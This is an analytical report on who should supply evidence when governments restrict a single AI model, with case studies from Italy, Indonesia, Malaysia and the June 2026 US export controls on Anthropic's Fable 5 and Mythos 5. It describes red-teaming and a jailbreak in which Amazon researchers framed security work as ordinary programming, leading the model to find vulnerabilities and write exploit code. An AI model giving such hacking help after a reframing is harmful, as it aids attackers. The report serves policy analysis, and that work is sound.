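# Who should produce the evidence when a government acts against a specific AI model

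## Government action against a single AI model: the basic terms and the cases so far

Government action against a single AI model is a decision by a public authority that stops, delays or narrows the use of one named system and leaves competing systems alone. A general regulation such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, binds every company within its scope, and lawmakers can justify it with general reasons. An order against one model needs facts about what that model did and whether rival products do the same. Somebody has to supply those facts, often within days. If they are wrong, the error harms the developer (the company that built the model) and its customers.

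A government can block a model's release or ask the developer to hold it back. Once a model is out, a government can restrict who may use it or, most drastically, order it withdrawn. In October 2026, for example, the US administration restricted use by banning the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies, as Farrell (2026) reported in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the ban did not cover private computers or personal use.

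In practice these forms overlap. The US order of 12 June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic, formally barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer.

### The vocabulary of the evidence

Much of the evidence about a model's dangers comes from red-teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might spend a week before launch trying to get a chatbot to write malicious code. Developers also automate this work. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company used more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours of computing time on automated attacks against GPT-5.6 and brought in outside experts to attack it by hand.

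These attacks target a model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited hacking requests. A separate classifier also scans the output as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation.

A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as explaining one kind of software flaw, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class, such as complying with almost any hacking request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry. If that is right, a government that finds one has learned little about whether the model is worse than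 its rivals. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, which it made on the day of the directive. But OpenAI, a competitor, keeps a standing process for dealing with newly discovered jailbreaks, which suggests that it also expects some to succeed.

A jailbreak's capability gain is what the jailbroken model lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow. If a free model gives the same help without a jailbreak, the gain is zero.

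Two further terms come from the law. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence falls short. Indonesia placed it on the company in January 2026, when it kept the chatbot Grok blocked until its owner could show compliance (Bernama, *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance*, 2026). The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker may act, so a government that bears the burden can still meet it easily if the standard is low enough. Italy set a low standard when it acted against ChatGPT in 2023. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) noted that the order was an interim decision based on preliminary findings, without a full assessment of the case.

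### Five cases

Authorities have used very different legal tools, and the evidence has come from very different places.

| Case | Action taken | Who supplied the evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and ChatGPT, March 2023 | Regulator barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy; OpenAI blocked Italian users | The regulator's own inquiry, after press coverage and a data breach | OpenAI made changes; service returned on 28 April 2023 |
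| Italy and DeepSeek, January 2025 | Same kind of bar, with immediate effect | Consumer groups, then the regulator's own checks | Order set no end date; app left the stores, but the website stayed reachable |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok, January 2026 | Both countries blocked access | The regulators, citing images that Grok produced | Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, Indonesia at the start of February, both on the company's assurances |
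| US and Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export controls barred foreign nationals; Anthropic took both models offline | Amazon | US lifted the controls on 30 June, on conditions |
| US and GPT-5.6, June 2026 | White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release | OpenAI's own previews and tests, then government testing | General release on 9 July |

Only the two American cases concerned named models, since the Italian and Grok cases were, strictly speaking, about services. OpenAI offers successive models through ChatGPT, and the Italian regulator restricted the handling of personal data regardless of which model was used.

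Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened its ChatGPT inquiry on its own initiative. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, report that the Garante found OpenAI gave people no notice about the data it collected and had no proper legal basis for training on it. The Garante also found that ChatGPT sometimes got facts about people wrong, and that nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13. None of these findings required a red team, and most required only a browser and a reading of the law. The order of 30 March 2023 bound OpenAI as soon as the company received it, so it was an emergency order, meaning one that takes effect before the affected company has had a full hearing. OpenAI then had twenty days to respond.

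Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), a notice of 12 April, set unusually clear conditions for reopening the service. OpenAI had until the end of the month to meet requirements including a privacy notice, an age gate and a way for people to object to the use of their data. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI wrote back describing its changes and reopened the service on 28 April.

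The DeepSeek case moved faster and began outside the government. On 28 January 2025 the consumer group Altroconsumo and its umbrella body sent the Garante an analysis of DeepSeek's data policies and asked for a temporary restriction, according to Euroconsumers' *The full story of DeepSeek* (2025). The Garante questioned the companies behind the chatbot the same day. By Euroconsumers' account, they had until 17 February to answer. They replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

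The Italian regulator had a consumer group's complaint about DeepSeek, but it based its order on what it had seen for itself. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that the app had gone from the Italian stores but that the website still worked and existing users could log in. It also records that the privacy policy was available only in English and that DeepSeek stored the data in China. The Garante acted quickly, and this may show in the order, which is dated January 2025 but cites a privacy policy "updated as of 5 December 2025". The order also imposes a "definitive" limitation, although the investigation was only beginning.

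Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that DeepSeek obeyed only in part, since people who already had the app could keep using it and the website stayed up. Italy's competition authority later took a milder course in its own case against DeepSeek. According to PPC Land (2026), it closed the case in April 2026 without a fine, in return for binding commitments to warn users about hallucinations, the false statements that models make up.

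Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so a day later, after users used it to produce sexually explicit images of people without their consent, according to Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). The Malaysian regulator had already sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards. X replied twice, and its replies became part of the case against it. The regulator judged them insufficient because they relied mainly on users to report bad content, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026).

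Both governments also lifted their blocks on the basis of the company's assurances. Malaysia restored access after the platform confirmed new security measures (The Vibes, *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*, 2026). Indonesia accepted a written commitment from X and kept the right to suspend Grok again (RTHK, *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*, 2026). An Indonesian official promised continuous verification of the measures, but this was to take place after access was restored (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

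In the Fable case, the finding came from another company, Amazon, which took its concerns about a jailbreak to US officials, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. The government lifted the controls eighteen days after imposing them, and Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that it kept the power to reimpose them.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the model at first to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before hostile governments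 and criminals could get the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). That is a reason for caution about any powerful new model and does not depend on a particular flaw in GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had by then been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, and about 20 companies received the preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts differ on how much control the government had. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers first had to get government clearance. In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The company went along with the process but objected to making it the long-term default.

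The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, then ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the result as a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted," and pointed to a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July.

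### Five jobs that need different people

Arguments about who should "oversee" AI tend to conflate five separate jobs: producing a finding, having someone else repeat the test to see whether the finding holds (replication), judging how dangerous the confirmed behaviour is, deciding what to do, and reviewing that decision afterwards. A body can be very good at one of these jobs and a poor choice for another.

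Altroconsumo had no legal powers and openly wanted a restriction, but its analysis was still useful because the Garante could check the main points in an afternoon. An interested party, meaning anyone who gains or loses by the decision, often has the best access to a model and the strongest motive to look for faults. That justifies accepting its reports, but not letting it decide what they mean.

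Replication requires the same model in the same configuration, enough detail to repeat the method, and a tester other than the party that reported the finding. This is easy when the finding is that a website still accepts logins. It can be hard for a jailbreak, since OpenAI concedes that no evaluation covers every product configuration. The developer can usually repeat the test fastest, but it also has a strong incentive to conclude that the result is minor. Anthropic examined the report that it believed lay behind the June order and found that other public models had the same capability. It may well have been right, but it was assessing a claim about its own model.

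Judging how dangerous a jailbreak is takes knowledge that a red-teamer may not have. Whether a model's help with a software flaw matters depends on how attackers work and what other tools they already have, and intelligence agencies hold some of that knowledge but cannot publish it. A government may therefore be better placed than any laboratory to assess the threat, even if it could not have found the jailbreak itself.

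Deciding whether to act is a separate matter, because it means weighing the danger against the harm to everyone who relies on the model. It requires legal authority and someone who must answer for the result. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that it is necessary to "separate the referee from the team players", and he would give government the authority despite its present capabilities. Helen Toner, head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, wants neither industry nor government in full control. She favours a technically capable agency that works closely with developers, alongside outside audits and legal liability, and she would put the burden on companies to show that they are not taking unreasonable risks. Leahy and Toner disagree more about how much technical skill the decision-maker needs than about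 who it should be.

Review requires a decision to examine and some distance from that decision. If the White House is right that it neither required nor granted permission for GPT-5.6, OpenAI had no decision to appeal. The Italian case is a fuller example of review. The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and it fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine because the wrong authority had imposed it. Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority for OpenAI in February 2024, when it recognised the company's Irish subsidiary, so the Garante should have handed the case over.

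A judge is well equipped to settle a question like that, but much less equipped to determine whether a jailbreak works. OpenAI's lawsuit challenged the fine and a publicity campaign that came with it, not the emergency order of 2023. The block on ChatGPT had by then been over for almost three years.

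## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American order against Anthropic is the best documented of the five cases because so many of the people involved talked to reporters, though nearly all did so anonymously and most were defending one side. Amazon's report is much harder to obtain. In mid-June, Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. She got her copy from Anthropic.

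Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. If Fable 5's safeguards failed against hacking requests of every kind, anyone with an account would have a hacking tool of a kind that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public.

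### What officials knew before the launch

The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute both took part in red-teaming Fable 5 before its public release. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the testing, which Anthropic put at thousands of hours in total. Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release on 9 June and met no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

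Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic later went further and said it had received explicit approval. An administration official complained there that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the possibility when it launched Fable 5. Both sides had reason to expect that someone would eventually get past the safeguards. Neither side's account suggests that they had agreed how serious a jailbreak would have to be before the model was withdrawn.

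The administration and Anthropic also had little trust left in each other. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The two sides then quarrelled over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Officials considered export controls but held off once Anthropic cut the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

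Herrera and Nolan also relay the Post's claim that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the NSA already wanted export controls when it looked at Amazon's evidence, which helped bring them about.

### From Amazon's finding to the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June, and within two days researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They presented security work as ordinary programming, and Fable 5 then pointed out software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

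On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. He mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks could damage the financial system. Jassy and Bessent spoke the same day. Amazon shared its report with officials that night, according to Axios, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

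By Friday morning the matter had reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. She discussed it with Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), the closest account of that day. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

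This is the only check by anyone other than Amazon that the administration reportedly made before the order, and it is known only from one remark by an unnamed official. The remark does not make clear whether NSA analysts ran the technique on Fable 5 themselves, which would count as replication, or only read the report and found it convincing. It is also unclear whether they tried the technique on any other model.

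A person close to Anthropic said that officials asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon on Friday and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. Officials say Anthropic first told them he was at a wellness retreat, which the company calls "absolutely false". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

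Amodei joined three calls with a changing group of officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the jailbreak was narrow and therefore much less dangerous than a universal one. He asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Even the timing of the ultimatum is uncertain. If the 90 minutes began at 1 pm, they ran out almost three hours before the government acted. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead places the deadline after the formal order. In that version, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with a legal order rather than to answer an allegation. Accounts from Anthropic's side consistently place the deadline in the first call.

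Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that he did cite a legal ground, an unacceptable risk that the models could end up with foreign military intelligence. That ground described the danger in the regulations' own terms and gave Anthropic no facts to dispute.

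Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had switched off both models worldwide.

That evening Anthropic said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed lay behind the order, but it was responding without confirmation that this was the right document. No account explains exactly how Anthropic got the report, though Amazon is the most likely source. Anthropic could therefore truthfully complain that the government had shown it nothing in writing, even if officials were also right to say that the company knew what the problem was.

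| Time (Washington) | Who had Amazon's report | Who had tested the finding | What Anthropic had been shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 June | Amazon | Amazon's researchers | Notice of the finding from Amazon |
| 11 June, night | Amazon and senior officials | Amazon only | Nothing from the government |
| 12 June, during the calls | The same, apparently with the NSA | Amazon; the NSA's check is of unknown depth | A verbal description from the government |
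| 12 June, evening | The same, and Anthropic, if it had the right report | The same; Anthropic had compared other models | A letter with no details of the threat |
| Late June | Amazon, the government, Anthropic and Moussouris | Amazon and Anthropic; CAISI had tested the safeguards | The report and evidence, in a joint review |

### Eighteen days of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and the Commerce Department was due to meet them the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled with the controls still in place, according to Herrera and Nolan. They cite press accounts that officials were insisting on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible for any model.

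The two sides agreed on how to proceed once they looked at the evidence together. By Anthropic's account, it spent about two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It concluded that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done, but it changed the safeguards anyway. A new classifier now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding.

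Anthropic also says that the government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick signed the order. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so the testers' view doesn't contradict the order, but the order then needed evidence that the gap was serious.

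On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, and allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got access. So the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for selected users, while the public version stayed off. This makes sense if officials were worried about who could use the model's abilities.

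Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He did not elaborate. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that other agencies had already judged Fable 5 safe to return, but that it still needed clearance from the Pentagon and the NSA. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

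Most of what is public about the terms comes from Anthropic. It promised designated government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so they can run their own tests before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, let them test the fixes, set aside computing power for government research and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity.

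Anthropic calls these promises "commitments" that build partly on existing work, and it does not say that the government made them conditions of lifting the order. But Anthropic made them while the government was keeping its main product offline, so they were hardly voluntary in the usual sense.

None of the promises binds the government. Officials did not commit to showing Anthropic the evidence next time, or to giving it more than an afternoon to respond.

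### The rival accounts

The administration's case begins with Anthropic's own warnings, since Amodei had compared the dangers of his company's technology to a nuclear bomb. Officials told Cai and Haslett they were baffled that he would not take a model down over a known security hole. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the argument that David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, made on X on 13 June. By his account, a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the barrier between the consumer product and Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the government asked Amodei to repair the barrier or withdraw the product, and Amodei declined. Sacks thought a bypass was hard to call anything but serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

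Other officials put more weight on Anthropic's conduct. One spoke of the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, and several of the article's sources said the government had made clear that this release was the first test of the new executive order on AI. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order against the models if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

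The administration also has an answer to the complaint that it singled out one developer. An official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set, so a gap in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same gap elsewhere. This argument is sound if the bypass gave users access to capabilities that other models lack, but the administration has offered the public only assurances that it did, and no test results.

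Anthropic replied that the process was unfair and the finding minor. It had let the government test the model, warned that narrow jailbreaks would occur, and built several layers of defence so that one failure would not be a disaster. It then had an hour and a half to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a threat that nobody would describe. Anthropic later called the behaviour a borderline case. It said its filters deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and the bypass had unlocked only requests within that margin.

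However, Anthropic's two statements do not fully match. On 12 June, it described a demonstration that had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It did not mention the code showing how to exploit one of them until 30 June. Anthropic says every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, so the omission may have seemed unimportant. But the code was the part of the report most likely to alarm an official, and Anthropic should have mentioned it in the first statement.

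Amazon has said the least. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks and that it does not share the details. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* reports that Amazon did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic's models.

The most favorable account of Amazon's conduct comes from people who know its side of the story. They say its researchers found a flaw and told the developer first. Jassy then raised it with the government and stressed to Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models. If that is right, Amazon described an industry-wide problem and the government responded with an order against one company. Amazon also has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which complicates any simple account of its motives.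 Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, but they write that he would almost certainly have known how tense relations already were.

Moussouris is the only person outside these three parties to have given a detailed public account of the report. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee and spent years helping to renegotiate international export controls that had accidentally covered defensive security work. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's older Opus model on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused the direct request, and getting test scripts out of it afterwards took several manual steps.

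She concluded that the researchers had shown a model finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair, which is work defenders need every day. In her view, there was no real bypass to fix, and any attempted fix would only make the model worse at defence.

This proved half right. A fix was possible, since Anthropic trained a filter that stops the technique almost every time. But the filter also blocks more legitimate work, as she had predicted.

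Her review has limits as evidence. Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and her post describes no tests of her own. She could say what Amazon's researchers had done and whether it looked alarming to someone with her experience, but not whether more determined people could get further with the same approach. The administration did not raise that objection. According to Axios, it described her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly.

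Many of her colleagues agreed. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that on 14 June a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, sent Lutnick and Cairncross an open letter entitled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It had over 40 signatories that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", and that models from OpenAI and from China could do the same things.

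In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said the White House had been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", a short demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can use a proof of concept as a blueprint, and defenders use it to understand what they must repair. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into complete attacks without human help, and that Amazon was not claiming Fable 5 could search an entire operating system for flaws. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns also said those concerns centred on proofs of concept.

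The number of signatures on the letter should not count for much on the narrow technical question. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper, and many of them presumably wanted the model back for their own work. The letter is good evidence that practitioners regard this kind of help as normal, but it cannot establish what Amazon found.

### What is still disputed

It is unclear whether the government asked Amazon to test Fable 5. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to a request for feedback, but Herrera and Nolan's two sources said Jassy raised the matter on a call about something else. In Sacks's version, the partner simply came forward. Nolan (2026) treated the question as open in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The accounts could all be true if Amazon's researchers tested the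 model on their own initiative and officials asked for details afterwards. Whether the government requested the test matters because a government that commissions a test can specify what to test, including whether rival models behave the same way.

The accounts also differ on whether Anthropic refused a fix. Sacks says Amodei refused one. Someone familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "this is not a real issue". A senior White House official described begging the company for hours to cooperate, and a person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging or asking, only a deadline. Another source close to the company says it never refused to resolve the problem.

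Everyone agrees that Amodei did not promise to take the model down. It is less clear whether he turned down a repair, because it is doubtful anyone could have offered one that afternoon. The new filter came out of the talks that followed. Anthropic chose to argue, and its only alternative was probably to withdraw the model at once.

Little is known about the five other companies. Axios reported only that they had called officials, while Fox Business wrote that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. No company has come forward, and no second report has surfaced. Anthropic understood on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Moussouris's reading and Stamos's remarks contradict the claim about full abilities, at least for Amazon. The five may have made independent discoveries or passed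 on worries about something they had heard. Until that is clear, their calls do not count as replication.

It is unclear whether suspicions about China influenced the order, or whether they mattered more than the jailbreak. The news site Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access. Tom's Hardware took this to mean access to Mythos, while Nolan took it to mean that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Nolan adds that Semafor could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic told Semafor that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

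The earlier dispute over the South Korean company is a stronger link, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* suggested that Amazon's finding was only the final trigger. Gizmodo also noted that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Washington Post, which broke that story. But the order gives the theory some support. Lutnick cited diversion to foreign military intelligence as his reason, and he also restricted Mythos 5, which the public could not use and which a flaw in Fable 5's extra safeguards would hardly affect. If the real worry was access, the allegation Anthropic spent that Friday rebutting was not the main reason for the order.

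### The questions from Congress

Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, put most of these points to Lutnick in a letter on 18 June. The letter, which Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. They asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind his decision and to identify the officials, contractors or outside evaluators who had helped prepare them. They also asked for the factual basis of the claimed military intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, and what the results were.

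Several of the members' questions concerned fairness. They asked when anyone in government had first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether the government had asked the company to pause or fix the model voluntarily, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to respond. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access, and by what criteria.

The members wrote that they were "particularly interested" in the standards, criteria and "evidentiary thresholds" that the department had applied. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, also gave this prominence. But the members did not directly ask in any of their twelve numbered questions how strong the evidence had to be, so an official could have answered all twelve without stating a standard of proof.

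The members wanted a reply by 26 June, which turned out to be the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back. No published reply has come to light. The closest thing to a reply came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export control bureau, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler had joined some of the calls on 12 June. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but he insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

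When members pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the task belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He did not produce an evaluation or say when anyone had carried one out. CAISI's only reported verdict on Fable 5's safeguards is a favourable one, which Anthropic relayed. A classified, unfavourable assessment may exist, and there could be good reasons to keep it classified. But without at least a date and an author, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials evaluated the model before restricting it or relied on Amazon's report and the NSA's opinion of that report.

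Kessler did answer one of the House members' procedural questions. The order had gone through no interagency review, and he said that "is informed" letters do not require one. He also told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order's voluntary path.

Five senators were still seeking answers on 3 August, when they complained in a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) that Commerce and Anthropic had settled the matter "outside of public view". They came closer than the House members to asking for a standard of proof. They asked how the administration decides that a risk is sufficient to justify restrictions, which officials evaluate it, and whether independent experts can take part. They also asked what chance a company gets to submit its own technical evidence, and how officials will distinguish an isolated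 jailbreak from a repairable flaw or an unacceptable danger.

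## What investors, cloud hosts, competitors and others stand to gain

Almost everyone with close knowledge of a leading AI model has a stake in what happens to it. The developer sells it, and investors own part of the developer. A cloud host, which runs another company's model on its own computers and sells access to it, takes a share of the revenue. Competitors lose customers to it. Outsiders can test a public model through an ordinary account, but they rarely see the usage logs or the design of the safeguards.

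A stake in the outcome tells an official which mistakes a source could profit from. It does not prove that the source made them.

| Source | What it knows that others do not | What it gains by overstating a danger | What it gains by keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | The developer's finances and plans | Leverage over the developer, or an advantage for a rival it also owns | The value of its shares |
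| Cloud host | How much customers use the model and how it runs on the host's systems | Protection from blame, and sales of other models | Fees and good relations with the developer |
| Competitor | Which weaknesses are normal in this kind of system | Customers, and rules that hurt the rival more | No scrutiny of the same weakness in its own model |
| Developer | The training, the safeguards, the logs and the unpublished tests | A reputation for power or for caution | Sales, and freedom from regulators |
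| Expert chosen by the developer | The confidential report, and how practitioners work | Attention, and work on the repair | Further invitations |
| Paid evaluator | How several developers' models compare | Demand for more testing | The next contract |
| Government | Intelligence about attackers | Control over the technology, and cover if an attack follows | Its own use of the model, its secret sources and its record as a tester |

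### Amazon's several roles

Amazon, whose report led to the June order, fits at least three rows of this table and also sells to the government, which is in the last row. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values that stake at about $161 billion, compared with the roughly $18 billion Amazon had invested. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its share to 23.6% if it converted them all.

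Amazon's stake in June is known less exactly because Amazon did not publish its percentage. Eight days before the order, Fortune (2026) reported outside estimates in the mid-to-high teens. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes a filing in which Amazon valued its Anthropic shares at $32.0 billion and its convertible notes at $42.2 billion on 31 March. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon invested another $10 billion between April and June. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, so June was an awkward time for a shareholder to raise an alarm.

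Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of this class of stock as mainly "strategic business partners". So Amazon could warn Anthropic about a flaw and press for a fix, but it could not use its shares to force one.

As a host, Amazon earns money from Anthropic in two ways, and a shutdown affects them differently. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of about $11 billion a year. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the computers. Amazon also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and those fees stop if the model is shut down. Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds together made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months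 of 2026.

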